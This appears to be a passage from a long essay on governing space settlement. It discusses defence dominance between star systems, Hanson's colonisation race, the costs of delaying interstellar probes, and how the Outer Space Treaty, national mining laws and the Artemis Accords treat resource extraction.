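Claims beyond the solar system would be harder to undo if space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place is much easier than conquering it. The difficulties of high-speed travel give some reason to think it is. Ord notes that a craft close to the speed of light suffers far more from collisions with dust and has great difficulty slowing down. At 99% of light speed, a one-gram grain hits with the energy of about 130 kilotons of TNT, so defenders might protect a star system by scattering grit in an invader's path. The invader would also have to carry its weapons across light-years, while the defenders could use a whole star to power theirs.

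But these energies would also help an attacker who only wanted to destroy, because a missile doesn't need to slow down. Fired from ten light-years away at 99% of light speed, it would arrive about 37 days after the light from its launch. A planet would be an easy target, though a scattered swarm of collectors would be much harder to hit. Conquest might therefore be difficult even if destruction were easy. Nobody can say with confidence whether weapons or shields would prevail, since neither exists yet.

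If defence is easier than attack, the first settlers keep what they take, however they took it. Their neighbours can live without much fear of invasion, but the neighbours also can't correct an unfair division of resources or rescue anyone inside the settlers' territory.

If attack is easier than defense, a claim lasts only as long as its holder can deter everyone else. A later power could overturn an early grab or stop an atrocity. But every settlement would have reason to arm itself, and perhaps to strike first. A star that everyone had agreed to leave alone would need guards. Rules agreed before launch would still help, but they would have to prevent wars as well as unfair claims.

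### Hanson's race

Even if nobody attacked anyone, settlers racing to claim resources could waste much of what they reached. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument while trying to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he assumes that colonists differ in their values, that each colony decides for itself, that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, and that the first probe to reach a star gets it. He then asks what kind of colonist will be at the frontier after many generations.

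A colony in his model grows for $s$ years and spends its resources on new probes. The number of daughter colonies it can expect is

$$G=\frac{R(s)}{C\,A}$$

where $R(s)$ is what the colony has to spend after paying for a launcher, $C$ is the cost of each probe, and $A$ is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive the trip. The frontier's speed is the distance of each hop divided by the time from one landing to the next, including the years of growth. Waiting longer pays for more probes but slows the frontier down.

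Suppose resources double every year, each probe uses one unit, one probe in a thousand survives, and every flight takes ten years. A patient colony waits twelve years, launches about 4,000 probes and founds four colonies. A hasty one waits ten years, launches about 1,000 and founds one. After 220 years the hasty lineage has made eleven hops and the patient lineage ten. Some of the hasty lineage's descendants fall behind by chance, find room to multiply, and occupy the stars the patient lineage was heading for.

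Hanson finds that at a stable frontier, only one of the probes a colony launches survives to found another colony. If two survived, some colonists could trade the extra survivor for speed and pull ahead. Colonists would also spend heavily on tougher probes. With a constant risk of loss per light-year, a million probes that are twice as tough are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

The race favours colonists who care above all about staying in front. Those who stop to build a lasting civilisation, or who leave resources unused because they value them as they are, fall behind. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth and move on, so they would waste a great deal but not everything.

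The race might also start later than expected. In Hanson's model, colonists should stay home until local growth begins to slow, because a growing industry can soon build many more probes. By that logic, someone whose solar industry doubles every eight months should keep expanding it instead of rushing to send probes to other stars. But the result applies to colonists who want as many descendants as possible near the frontier. A government that feared a coming ban on launches might send its probes early.

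In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai suggested that the pressure Hanson described would act only at the borders between competing regions and have little effect on their interiors. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's colonists advance in many short hops, which gives selection plenty of time to work. In a model of long-range settlement, there are few generations and the pressures might lead to different strategies. If most probes flew directly from the solar system to their final galaxies, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, selection would have little time to change anyone's values, and the values of whoever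 launched the probes would matter more.

Colonists with kinder values might also be able to keep up with those who want only to expand. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with good lives has just as much reason to get there quickly, and can put off creating those lives until the race is over. They lose little by waiting if most of the usable energy is still there afterwards. Ord says that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and that dropping matter into black holes might release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Colonists can't recover the energy used in the race itself, and Forethought says it is unclear how much that would be. Nobody knows how quickly colonists could turn most of a star's energy into faster or more numerous probes.

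In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says that the mix of colonists' personalities depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Colonists in his model race because arriving first brings ownership, and an enforced rule on who owns which star would remove that incentive.

### One reckless settlement

Some dangers would remain even with perfect property rights. Jordan Stone argues that a single settlement might be able to destroy all the others, an idea known as the vulnerable universe hypothesis. If enough settlements made their own decisions for long enough, one would probably do it, by accident or on purpose.

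The clearest example is vacuum decay, which is speculative physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and an extreme event might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path without warning. Nobody knows whether our vacuum is unstable in this way, or whether any machine could trigger the change if it is.

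Stone also worries about faster-than-light travel, which would need physics that nobody has demonstrated and might let an attacker strike before anyone could detect the attack. Self-replicating weapons would need much engineering but no new physics, and a defended star system might be able to repel them. He also worries about very harmful ideas that spread from one civilisation to the next, although he can't point to a tested mechanism by which an idea could bring down an advanced society.

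This argument depends mainly on the large number of settlements. If each of 100 billion settled star systems had one chance in a billion of setting off such a catastrophe in a given century, there would be about a hundred catastrophes per century, and a single one would be enough. The calculation assumes that such a catastrophe is physically possible and that the settlements' choices are independent. If all of them ran closely related AI systems or came to share the same values, they might all avoid the danger or all make the same mistake.

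Creating vast suffering would require less exotic physics than vacuum decay. Forethought warns that a cruel or misguided civilisation could create suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. This would require creating enormous numbers of beings that can suffer, and whether digital minds can suffer is an open question. Unlike vacuum decay, the harm might never spread beyond one star system, but in a defence-dominant universe, outsiders could do nothing about it even if they knew. Forethought therefore wants the guardian AIs mentioned earlier to be on board before a probe leaves.

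### What a year of waiting costs

All these arguments favour taking time before the first probes leave. The obvious cost is that cosmic expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light-year per year, and a small change in radius changes the volume by three times the proportion:

$$\frac{\Delta N}{N}\approx\frac{3\,\Delta r}{r}=\frac{3\times1}{16.5\times10^{9}}\approx1.8\times10^{-10}$$

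Here $N$ is the number of reachable galaxies and $r$ is the radius in light-years. The loss is about one part in 5.5 billion a year, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000002% |
| 100 years | 0.000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
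| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but our own group of 55 galaxies |

The shares barely change for slower craft, down to about 2% of light speed. But slower craft can reach far fewer galaxies to begin with, because the reachable volume falls with the cube of the speed. At a tenth of light speed, craft could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as they could near light speed.

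Let $p$ be the chance that civilisation survives to expand, $q$ the average value of what it does with each galaxy, and $N$ the number of galaxies it can reach. The expected value is then roughly $p\times q\times N$. A year's wait lowers $N$ by one part in 5.5 billion, so it is worthwhile if it raises $p\times q$ by a larger proportion. If expansion has a 50% chance of going well, a ten-year wait has to raise that chance to about 50.0000001%. Waiting could also be worthwhile if it led to faster spacecraft. Ord says that a year's delay would be worth it for a speed increase of one part in 5 billion, and even a third of that would be enough, because the volume within reach depends on the cube of speed.

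With thresholds this tiny, the lost galaxies should almost never be the deciding factor in whether to wait years or centuries. That doesn't prove waiting is right. Waiting achieves nothing if nobody learns or agrees on anything in the meantime, and it makes things worse if a tyrant gains ground. If waiting lowered the chance of a good outcome by even a millionth of a percentage point, that harm would also far exceed the loss of three galaxies.

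Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) describes a much larger loss from waiting, measured in lives that could have existed, but still puts safety first. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the larger group of galaxies around our own, has 10¹³ stars, and that computers powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ people at once. Each century of delay would therefore lose about 10³⁸ potential lives. The paper puts this at about 10²⁹ lives a second, though the division gives closer to 3 × 10²⁸. Even if only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

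Bostrom concludes that avoiding extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of years or decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses everything. He estimates that cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His estimate counts the time in which resources go unused. Ord instead counts the galaxies that move out of reach, and by his figures a delay of about 50 million years would lose 1% of those that can be reached now. By either measure, a delay of a few centuries hardly matters.

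Bostrom's title phrase, "astronomical waste", originally described the cost of delay. Later writers tend to use it for the cost of failed or flawed expansion, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry in a forum wiki on effective altruism. Someone who cites astronomical waste may therefore be arguing for caution.

### What could make waiting dearer

Waiting loses little only if future lives matter as much as present ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year's delay loses about 1% of the value, some 55 million times as much as the galaxies lost in that year. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, and utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods. Governments and investors routinely discount future benefits, so they may find the argument less persuasive than philosophers do.

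Delay can also harm people who are alive now. Bostrom considers a view on which our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. Those people will die of old age unless medicine advances quickly, so anyone who holds this view must weigh speed against safety. He suggests assigning at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. How much they would gain is unclear, because extra wealth adds little to the well-being of someone already comfortable, though new technology might change that.

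The loss from waiting depends heavily on what is delayed. People alive today would lose little from a pause on interstellar probes, since the nearest large galaxy is millions of years away. A pause on industry in the solar system could delay cheap energy, and a pause on AI could delay medicine. The argument from Ord's figures applies only to the pause on probes, so people can accept it and still want asteroid mines as soon as possible.

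Staying in one place is also risky. Ord notes that independent settlements across many stars would make a civilisation more robust to disasters. If waiting exposed humanity to an extra one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, the expected loss would be about 5,500 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. That is a reason to build self-sufficient settlements early, but Stone's argument is a reason against having many that diverge from one another. A few settlements inside the solar system might protect against asteroids and plagues without sending out anything that could not be called back.

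Another reason to hurry is that rival civilisations might settle space first. Bostrom concedes that the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have settled part of it before we arrive. Waiting until we see a rival may not work, because light from a fast-expanding civilisation would reach us only shortly before the civilisation itself. Ord explains that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light will already have covered half the distance to Earth when astronomers can first see it. One spreading at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible.

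Even so, we could have alien rivals and still lose little by waiting. Suppose rivals surround us a billion light-years away, and both sides expand at nearly the speed of light. Ignoring cosmic expansion, each side gets about half the distance between them if both start at the same moment, and every year we delay moves the border half a light-year towards us. We then lose about one part in 330 million of our share each year, which is around 16 times Ord's figure but still negligible over a century.

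How much is lost by waiting also depends on dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space. Ord assumes that its density stays constant. If it grows stronger, the expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and an ambitious civilisation might have much less time. If it weakens enough for the acceleration to stop, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach. Ord says that the best estimates fit constant density to within about 10%, though they don't rule out the alternatives.

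The failure of an agreement on Earth could destroy far more value than the loss of galaxies to cosmic expansion. Suppose that a pact to hold back probes has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse would destroy a tenth of the future's expected value because the least scrupulous party would launch first. The expected loss is then 0.1% a year, more than five million times the loss from cosmic expansion. These numbers are only illustrative, but an agreement would have to be extraordinarily stable for cosmic expansion to be the larger loss.

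The danger from a breach of the pact also changes over time. If industry inside the solar system keeps growing, a party that breaks the pact in its fiftieth year can launch many more probes than one that breaks it in the first. The others will also have more industry with which to respond, but they need to detect the breach in time. If a probe leaves for the nearest star at 99% of light speed and they notice three weeks later, nothing they send can get there first.

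## What the Outer Space Treaty forbids and where it stops

No government has promised to hold back interstellar probes or to leave any of the Sun's light for latecomers. The closest thing to such a promise is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, count 118 states that have joined it. The treaty bars nations from appropriating any part of space but sets no limit on how much of it they may use (United Nations, 2002).

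The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts of the treaty. Kolosov (1997) dates the Soviet proposal for a binding treaty to 30 May 1966, and both governments submitted texts in June. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967), by two NASA lawyers, describes how a UN subcommittee of 28 nations worked through the drafts that summer and left a few issues to bilateral talks. The two powers were racing to the Moon, and Haqq-Misra traces the ban on appropriation partly to fears that one of them would extend its forces into space.

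Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up a claim to accept the Outer Space Treaty, because nobody had claimed the Moon, although a Soviet craft carrying a Soviet flag had already struck it. In Antarctica, by contrast, seven states already had territorial claims, so the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left those claims in place and banned new ones. Mining in space also seemed remote, and in 1959 a UN committee had advised that settlement and extensive exploitation of celestial bodies were too far off to need priority.

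### The main articles

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| I | All states may explore and use space on equal terms, with free access to every area of celestial bodies, and must do so for the benefit of all countries |
| II | No nation may appropriate outer space or celestial bodies by claim, use, occupation or any other means |
| VI | States answer for what their companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise them |
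| VIII | The state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it, and being in space doesn't change who owns it |
| IX | States must show due regard for one another's interests, and consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference |
| XII | States may visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on reasonable notice and a basis of reciprocity |
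| XVI | A state may withdraw on one year's written notice |

Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". According to Haqq-Misra, legal scholars generally don't read this as a duty to share technology or profits. It mainly gives every state the freedom to explore and use space without being shut out by another, though a country without rockets can't do much with that freedom.

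A company can't escape the treaty on the grounds that it isn't a state, because Article VI requires its government to supervise it. Barentine and Venkatesan think the United States is giving way to commercial pressure in how it supervises companies.

Article IX requires a state to consult others before it risks harmful interference, but the state doesn't need their consent and makes the first judgement about whether there is any risk. Article XII provides for visits only to installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so inspectors could ask to see a factory on an asteroid but not one floating beside it. Haqq-Misra nevertheless applies the article to space stations in general.

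### Owning the ice without owning the crater

Aganaba points out in *Deriving Meaning Through Treaty Interpretation* that Article II doesn't define "national appropriation". No article deals clearly with mining, either. A state plainly can't annex a lunar crater, but there is dispute over whether anyone may own the ice they dig out of it.

Supporters of extraction start from Article I, which makes space free for "use" as well as exploration. Using ice as rocket fuel means storing it and then burning it, so a right to use it would make little sense without a right to keep it. They read Article II as a rule about territory, since occupation and claims of sovereignty are ways states have traditionally gained land. The treaty's history gives this reading some support. Dembling and Arons describe lawyers in the years before the treaty asking whether a state could acquire a celestial body by discovery,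 occupation or annexation, as states had acquired land on Earth. Haqq-Misra also thinks that Article II doesn't necessarily prevent asteroid mining, so long as nobody treats a mine as a claim to the ground.

Resources extracted in space are usually compared to fish caught on the high seas, which belong to the crew that caught them. Diplomats were already comparing space with the sea during the early UN debates. In 1961 the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson told the General Assembly's political committee that freedom of space, like freedom of the seas, would serve every nation's interest. But he was arguing for open access, not for a right to remove minerals.

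Opponents can answer that a well-run fishery can feed latecomers indefinitely because cod reproduce, while a deposit of lunar ice is of no use to them once it is spent. The sea also offers a precedent that supports the opponents, because most states have put the minerals of the deep seabed under an international authority.

Opponents can also argue from the treaty's wording. Article II covers the Moon without separating its surface from its contents. The drafters also broadened the rule over time. A 1961 UN resolution ruled out national appropriation, and a 1963 declaration added the words about sovereignty, use, occupation and "any other means", which the treaty kept. If a state's courts protect a company's title to lunar ice, the state is arguably helping to appropriate part of the Moon by one of those other means. If two or three countries empty the best deposits, they will struggle to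 show that they acted in the interests of all countries, as Article I requires.

Some defenders of extraction also argue that a company may own the ground itself, because Article II bars only "national" appropriation. In 1959 the American Bar Association called for a ban on "exclusive appropriation", which would have covered companies more clearly. But a deed has little effect unless a state enforces it. If an American court ordered a Japanese rover out of a crater because an American company owned the crater, the United States would be exercising the authority over territory that Article II denies it. Article VI also obliges the United States to keep its companies within the treaty. This objection is weaker against owning extracted material, since states protect the ownership of fish and cargo without claiming the sea.

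The treaty's text supports owning moderate amounts of extracted material better than it supports a total ban, which would leave little of the freedom to use celestial bodies beyond landing on them and studying them. But the text doesn't define a moderate amount, and that limit would soon become the main question if an industry doubled every few months.

Governments' actions can change how the treaty is interpreted. Aganaba explains that under the general law of treaties, interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose, and may then consult the negotiating history. They must also consider later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. National mining laws and the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for civil space activity, are moving practice in one direction, but they don't yet show general agreement.

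### A company mines a whole asteroid

An asteroid 100 metres across and about twice as dense as water contains roughly a million tonnes of rock, as much mass as the colony at the start of the four-year Mercury calculation. Suppose an American company mines the whole asteroid.

The company may not claim the asteroid, and the United States may not grant it title. The company also may not order others away while it works, because every state has free access to all areas of a celestial body. But once the company has removed the whole asteroid, it has taken everything an owner could have taken without claiming ownership, and other states have nothing left to access.

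The fishing comparison is weakest here, because a trawler takes fish but leaves the sea. The company could reply that a small asteroid is more like a fish than a sea, and that millions of others remain. The treaty doesn't define "celestial body", so the company might even argue that a small asteroid is only a large boulder and doesn't count as one. These points are fair for a single asteroid, but much less persuasive if the company uses up every asteroid that is easy to reach.

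The American government could object most effectively, because it could refuse or withdraw the licence. Other governments could request consultations, but only about interference with activities in space, and a country with no mission to that asteroid would struggle to name any. A rival with a spacecraft could do more, because it could land and start digging too. As long as the rival showed due regard for the company's work, the company would have no legal ground for evicting it.

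Moving the company abroad might weaken American control. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counts 18 states that sit on the UN's space committee but haven't joined the treaty. Haqq-Misra considers a launch from such a country possible but unlikely, and expects it to have political repercussions.

### Machines occupy the lunar poles

The Moon has only a few very good sites, because they are at the poles, where there is ice and some of the high ground gets sunlight for most of the year. A company that filled these sites with robots could not claim the land, and its government could not build a military base or fortifications to protect it. Other states could ask to visit, but visits depend on reciprocity, so the company's government might argue that it owes no access to a state that has nothing on the Moon to open in return. Haqq-Misra notes that no state has yet tested the right to visit.

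The treaty's due-regard rule tends to favour whoever is already there. A newcomer that wants to drill nearby has to consult first if its dust or vibration might harm the existing machines. Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first arrivals to take the best sites, leaving later ones with places and activities that don't interfere. The Artemis Accords provide for "safety zones" around lunar operations. *The State of and Prospects for Space Governance* (Robinsen, 2020) reports that Chinese and Russian officials regard these zones as sovereign claims. The treaty contains no test for distinguishing a zone needed for safety from one used to claim territory.

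The treaty is also hard to apply to robots built in space by other robots. Article VIII gives a state jurisdiction over registered objects "launched into outer space", and Article VII makes launching states liable for damage those objects cause. A robot that other robots made from lunar metal was never launched. Article VIII does mention objects "constructed on a celestial body", but it treats them as a kind of launched object. That description fits a base assembled from parts sent from Earth much better than it fits a robot many generations removed from any launched machine.

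Article VI makes the company's government responsible for the whole operation, however many robots it uses. But it also requires continuing supervision, which would be difficult for a regulator if the number of robots doubled every month.

Probably only a state that could send its own machines could object effectively. Barentine and Venkatesan list only five countries that have landed on the Moon: the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Japan. Other countries could complain to the UN's space committee, but it decides by consensus, so the operator's government could block any action.

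### Collectors fill the best solar orbits

Jordan Stone claims that using a Dyson swarm to seize power is currently "completely legal". He points out that each step has a precedent. NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun, space agencies have kept samples from asteroids, and American law lets companies own what they mine in space.

A state could fill the best orbits near the Sun with collectors without ever claiming to own them. Article II covers these orbits because it applies to outer space as a whole, but whether it forbids this depends on how one reads the phrase "by means of use or occupation". On a narrow reading, the phrase means only that use and occupation can't create title, so the state could occupy the orbits for a century without owning them or breaking any rule. On a broad reading, the treaty forbids any use so lasting and exclusive that it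 amounts to appropriation. Haqq-Misra's account has elements of both readings. He writes that sustained occupation does not count as a claim to ownership, but also that arriving first cannot justify exclusive use.

Stone's precedents don't establish that the whole project would be "completely legal". The Parker probe takes a negligible amount of sunlight, while a full swarm would take nearly all of it. Article I promises every state the use of space on equal terms, which is hard to reconcile with a swarm that leaves other states almost no sunlight. Article IX would oblige the builder to consult any state whose collectors it was about to shade. Article III ties activities in space to the UN Charter, so attacking rivals with the swarm's power would be unlawful except in self-defence.

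Stone is closer to right about the early years, when other states could still act. A small swarm excludes nobody, and no article of the treaty sets a size at which use becomes appropriation. If governments set the limit at 1% of the Sun's output, a swarm that reached it would be fewer than seven doublings from capturing the full output. Governments would have nearly four and a half years to respond at the Mercury model's pace of one doubling every eight months, but less than seven months if the swarm doubled monthly. The duty to consult would do little for countries that hadn't yet built any collectors, because the swarm would not be interfering with any activity of theirs.

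A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light evenly in all directions would also dim the sunlight reaching Earth by 1%. Article IX's rule on harm to Earth's environment covers only harm from bringing extraterrestrial matter here. Countries whose harvests suffered might have a stronger claim under Article VII, which covers damage on Earth, provided collectors made in space count as launched objects.

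Any party to the treaty could request consultations about the swarm, but none could demand to visit collectors in open space, because the right to visit covers only facilities on celestial bodies. The bans on testing weapons and building military installations are also limited to celestial bodies, but the ban on stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction applies everywhere in space. In practice, the builder would have to listen to its suppliers' governments while it still needed parts from Earth, and to states that could attack the swarm while it was small.

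### Someone launches interstellar probes

The treaty sets no limit on how far into space it applies. Haqq-Misra argues that Articles I and II apply between the stars just as they do on the Moon, so nobody could acquire a planet at Alpha Centauri by sending a probe there. But Article I protects exploration, and no article requires anyone else's permission to launch the probe. The probe would also not disturb other states' activities, because no state has any around another star.

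Article IX also requires states to avoid harmful contamination of space. Most space agencies follow the standards of the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, to meet this duty. Those standards aren't binding, and Haqq-Misra notes that they have no specific requirements for interstellar missions.

The duty of continuing supervision gives objectors their best argument. Once a company's probe is four light-years away, an order from its government takes four years to arrive, and the government must wait at least another four to learn whether the probe carried it out. A strict reader could conclude that no government may authorise a company to send out self-replicating probes. The company might answer that onboard software can do the supervising. A government that launched its own probe would avoid the rule about private activities, but it would still have to ensure that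 its activities complied with the treaty.

The home government could stop the probe before launch, and other governments could pressure it to do so. After launch, nobody could enforce a legal objection, even a correct one.

### A slow treaty and a fast industry

In Article I, the parties promise equality but set no shares, fees or queue, so whoever arrives first can use what is there. They have no joint inspectorate and no court that can hear a case without both sides' consent. Barentine and Venkatesan conclude that the treaty depends on goodwill, with no real means of enforcement and no way to settle disputes permanently.

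Even information sharing is undeveloped. Under Article XI, states agree to report the nature, location and results of their activities as far as is practicable. More than half a century later, according to United Nations proceedings, a working group is still preparing a template for sharing this information.

This matters much only if space industry grows fast, because the time governments need to respond then becomes a serious problem. The treaty itself was negotiated under favourable conditions, since both superpowers wanted an agreement and the UN had already endorsed the main principles in 1963. The table shows how much an industry would grow during that negotiation and during the notice period for leaving the treaty.

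| Process | Time | Growth if doubling takes 5 years | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Soviet proposal to UN approval of the text | 6.7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | about 100 times |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 1.1 times | 2.8 times | about 4,100 times |
| From the Soviet proposal to entry into force | 16.4 months | 1.2 times | 4.1 times | about 84,000 times |

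Amending the treaty could easily take longer. Article XV requires acceptance by a majority of the parties, currently 60 of 118. An amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the state with the fastest-growing industry could decline. In 2026, the American delegate called the current framework effective and rejected the need for further binding agreements on fundamental issues, according to the record of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

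Article XVI lets a state leave the treaty without giving reasons or settling its disputes first. If other governments accused it of appropriating the lunar ice, it could give notice immediately and be out within a year, perhaps before the dispute was resolved. It would remain responsible for any earlier breach, but nobody could force it into court. Meanwhile, its industry could keep growing without any claim to title.

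But the notice of withdrawal would also warn a first mover's rivals a year in advance, when they might still be able to respond. A careful first mover would have good reason not to send it. It could instead stay in the treaty, describe everything it did as use, and let its machines fill the available space. Withdrawing would remove a legal obstacle to claiming title, but the first mover might not need title. Haqq-Misra points out that a state can also just ignore a treaty, which would give no formal warning.

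### What the treaty still does

Barentine and Venkatesan criticize the treaty but call it "our best option to date", because an inadequate institution may still have no replacement. Haqq-Misra counts the spacefaring states among its parties, and Robinsen found that it remained uncontested after fifty years. Governments that disagree about mining still base their arguments on the treaty. Aganaba observes that the 2020 US space policy, which commits the country to pursuing space resources, also repeats the ban on national appropriation.

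*The Outer Space Treaty*, a scholarly overview, explains that the treaty's negotiators knew they could establish only certain foundations, so it would be unfair to judge the treaty as a failed attempt at a complete code.

The most valuable of these foundations is a presumption against title. Anyone who claims to own part of the Moon must first explain why Article II doesn't apply, while those who object don't have to show that they own anything. This could matter long before a case reached court. According to lawyers quoted by Aganaba, a mining company first asks whether it can secure a legal right to the deposit. No government can give the company the kind of title to an asteroid that it could get to a deposit on Earth, so lenders and insurers have reason to be wary.

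The presumption also affects who looks like the aggressor. A rival that lands beside a mine is using a right that every party to the treaty has, and a company that drives it off has to justify the force. A first mover with most of the Sun's energy could ignore this, but one that still depended on launch sites and suppliers on Earth would find that harder, because other governments would have a legal reason to cut it off.

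A state that left the treaty might still be bound by its ban on appropriation. In 1967 Dembling and Arons already saw support for a rule of customary law against claims of sovereignty in space. Customary law forms when states generally act in a certain way and accept that they must, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If the ban has this status, a state that withdrew might escape the treaty's detailed duties on visits and supervision but would still have no right to annex the Moon. The state would probably dispute this, and custom can change if enough states begin to act differently.

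## How national laws and practice are changing the treaty's meaning

Governments can change what the Outer Space Treaty means without amending it, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties later practice counts if it "establishes the agreement of the parties" on what a text means. Practice includes laws, official statements, purchases and landings, as well as other governments' responses to them. If one country's companies sold lunar ice for twenty years while every other government bought it or raised no objection, a court would have good reason to conclude that they all considered the sales lawful.

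The treaty's drafters chose not to deal with mining, which left a lot to be settled by later practice. In October 1966 the French delegate asked whether "use" of the Moon included exploiting it, such as by extracting minerals. The Soviet delegate replied that no activity on the Moon could justify national appropriation, but that a treaty could deal only with the problems of its own time. Delegates had already gone further on ownership in August, when a Belgian delegate noted that several delegations took the ban on appropriation to cover private ownership as well as sovereignty, and that nobody seemed to have contradicted them.

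A small act can establish a large right because precedents rarely specify a quantity. Suppose governments accept that a company may dig up 500 grams of lunar soil and sell it. The natural rule to draw is that extraction isn't appropriation. A company that later removes a million-tonne asteroid can cite the same rule for two billion times as much material. Its opponents would then need an exception to a settled rule, whereas today they can still contest the rule itself. Few diplomats will start a dispute over 500 grams of soil, even though objecting would do little harm now, while there is no industry to shut down.

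But "agreement of the parties" is a demanding test, and a handful of the treaty's 118 parties can't meet it alone. The legal scholar Philip De Man argues that interpreters should be especially strict here, because the treaty promises equality to all states but only a few can produce the practice that would reinterpret it. Those few could also change the law through custom. If no other states are mining, most of the relevant conduct will be theirs, and a custom that grew out of it could bind countries that never took part.

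### Mining laws and a purchase of soil

The American reading is much older than the current plans for mining. In 1979 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told a Senate committee that the ban on appropriation covers natural resources only while they are "in place". Congress put that view into law in 2015 with the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which gives American citizens and companies the right to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" any asteroid or space resource they lawfully obtain. *Star Wars* (2025), in which the British think tank Common Wealth attacks the privatisation of space, notes that the Act also disclaims American sovereignty over any celestial body.

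The Act protects only what a company obtains in line with the international obligations of the United States. The legal dispute is about what those obligations are, so the Act doesn't resolve it. It matters as practice because it records what Congress believes the treaty allows. The Act is still American law, although Planetary Resources, an asteroid-mining company that lobbied hard for it, has since gone out of business.

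Three other countries followed. Luxembourg passed a law on commercial space mining in 2017 and offered subsidies to mining companies that incorporated there. The United Arab Emirates passed one in 2019 that anticipates mining but put off creating a licensing system. Japan's 2021 law lets companies ask the government for permission to extract and use space resources. The Japanese lunar company ispace welcomed the law, saying it meant Japanese firms may "operate continuously in a fixed location on the Moon". That claim goes further than owning extracted ice, because a company that never leaves a deposit effectively has exclusive use of it.

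Companies can also choose which of these laws to work under. A government that imposes strict conditions may lose its mining firms to a country with looser ones, much as shipowners register vessels in countries with light regulation. The resulting practice could reflect whatever the most permissive regulator allows.

In September 2020 NASA invited companies to collect between 50 and 500 grams of lunar soil, photograph it, and sell it to the agency without bringing it to Earth. NASA might never pick the soil up. Jim Bridenstine, who then ran NASA, said the aim was to establish a "norm of behavior" under which companies may extract resources in compliance with the treaty. That December, NASA signed contracts with two American companies, the Japanese company ispace, and ispace's subsidiary in Luxembourg. Including ispace helped the American case, because Japan or Luxembourg would have to authorise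 any sale by the company.

### The Artemis Accords

In October 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords are a political commitment and create no treaty obligations, so they are weaker evidence of legal agreement than a treaty would be.

The word "inherently" further weakens the Artemis Accords as support for the American position. If extraction is not inherently appropriation, some extraction might still be. The signatories didn't say which, but the obvious candidates are operations that take all of a resource. The word wasn't in the summary that NASA published in May 2020, before negotiations with its partners, and it probably reflects a compromise.

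The Accords also provide for safety zones. A state announces an area around its operation where other people's activities could cause harmful interference, and the others coordinate with it before they enter. The signatories agreed that a zone should suit the size and nature of the operation, end when the operation ends, and respect free access to celestial bodies. Common Wealth describes these zones as areas of "non-interference and exclusion". The signatories' description would probably be fairer in the first month of a mine's life, but if the mine runs for fifty years, the temporary zone keeps rivals out for that whole time.

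Support for the Accords has grown quickly. Malta became the 65th signatory in May 2026, according to Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026). *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) reported a total of 76 by 28 September, after Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino joined. NASA then welcomed Uzbekistan as the 77th, and MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026) reported in October that Vietnam had become the 78th. Even if all 78 are also parties to the Outer Space Treaty, at least 40 treaty parties haven't signed the Accords.

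The signatories of the Artemis Accords are no longer just rich American allies. Tech Times lists India, Brazil, Nigeria, Angola and Bangladesh among them, which makes it harder to describe the American reading of the treaty as one that developing countries reject. But signing brings other benefits. According to Common Wealth, the United States made compliance with the Accords a condition of joining NASA-led projects such as the Artemis Moon programme. When NASA announced Vietnam's signature, it mentioned satellites, radar and soil-moisture research, but not mining. A country that signs to get help with satellites has accepted the sentence on extraction, but may not have carefully considered what it means for asteroid mining.

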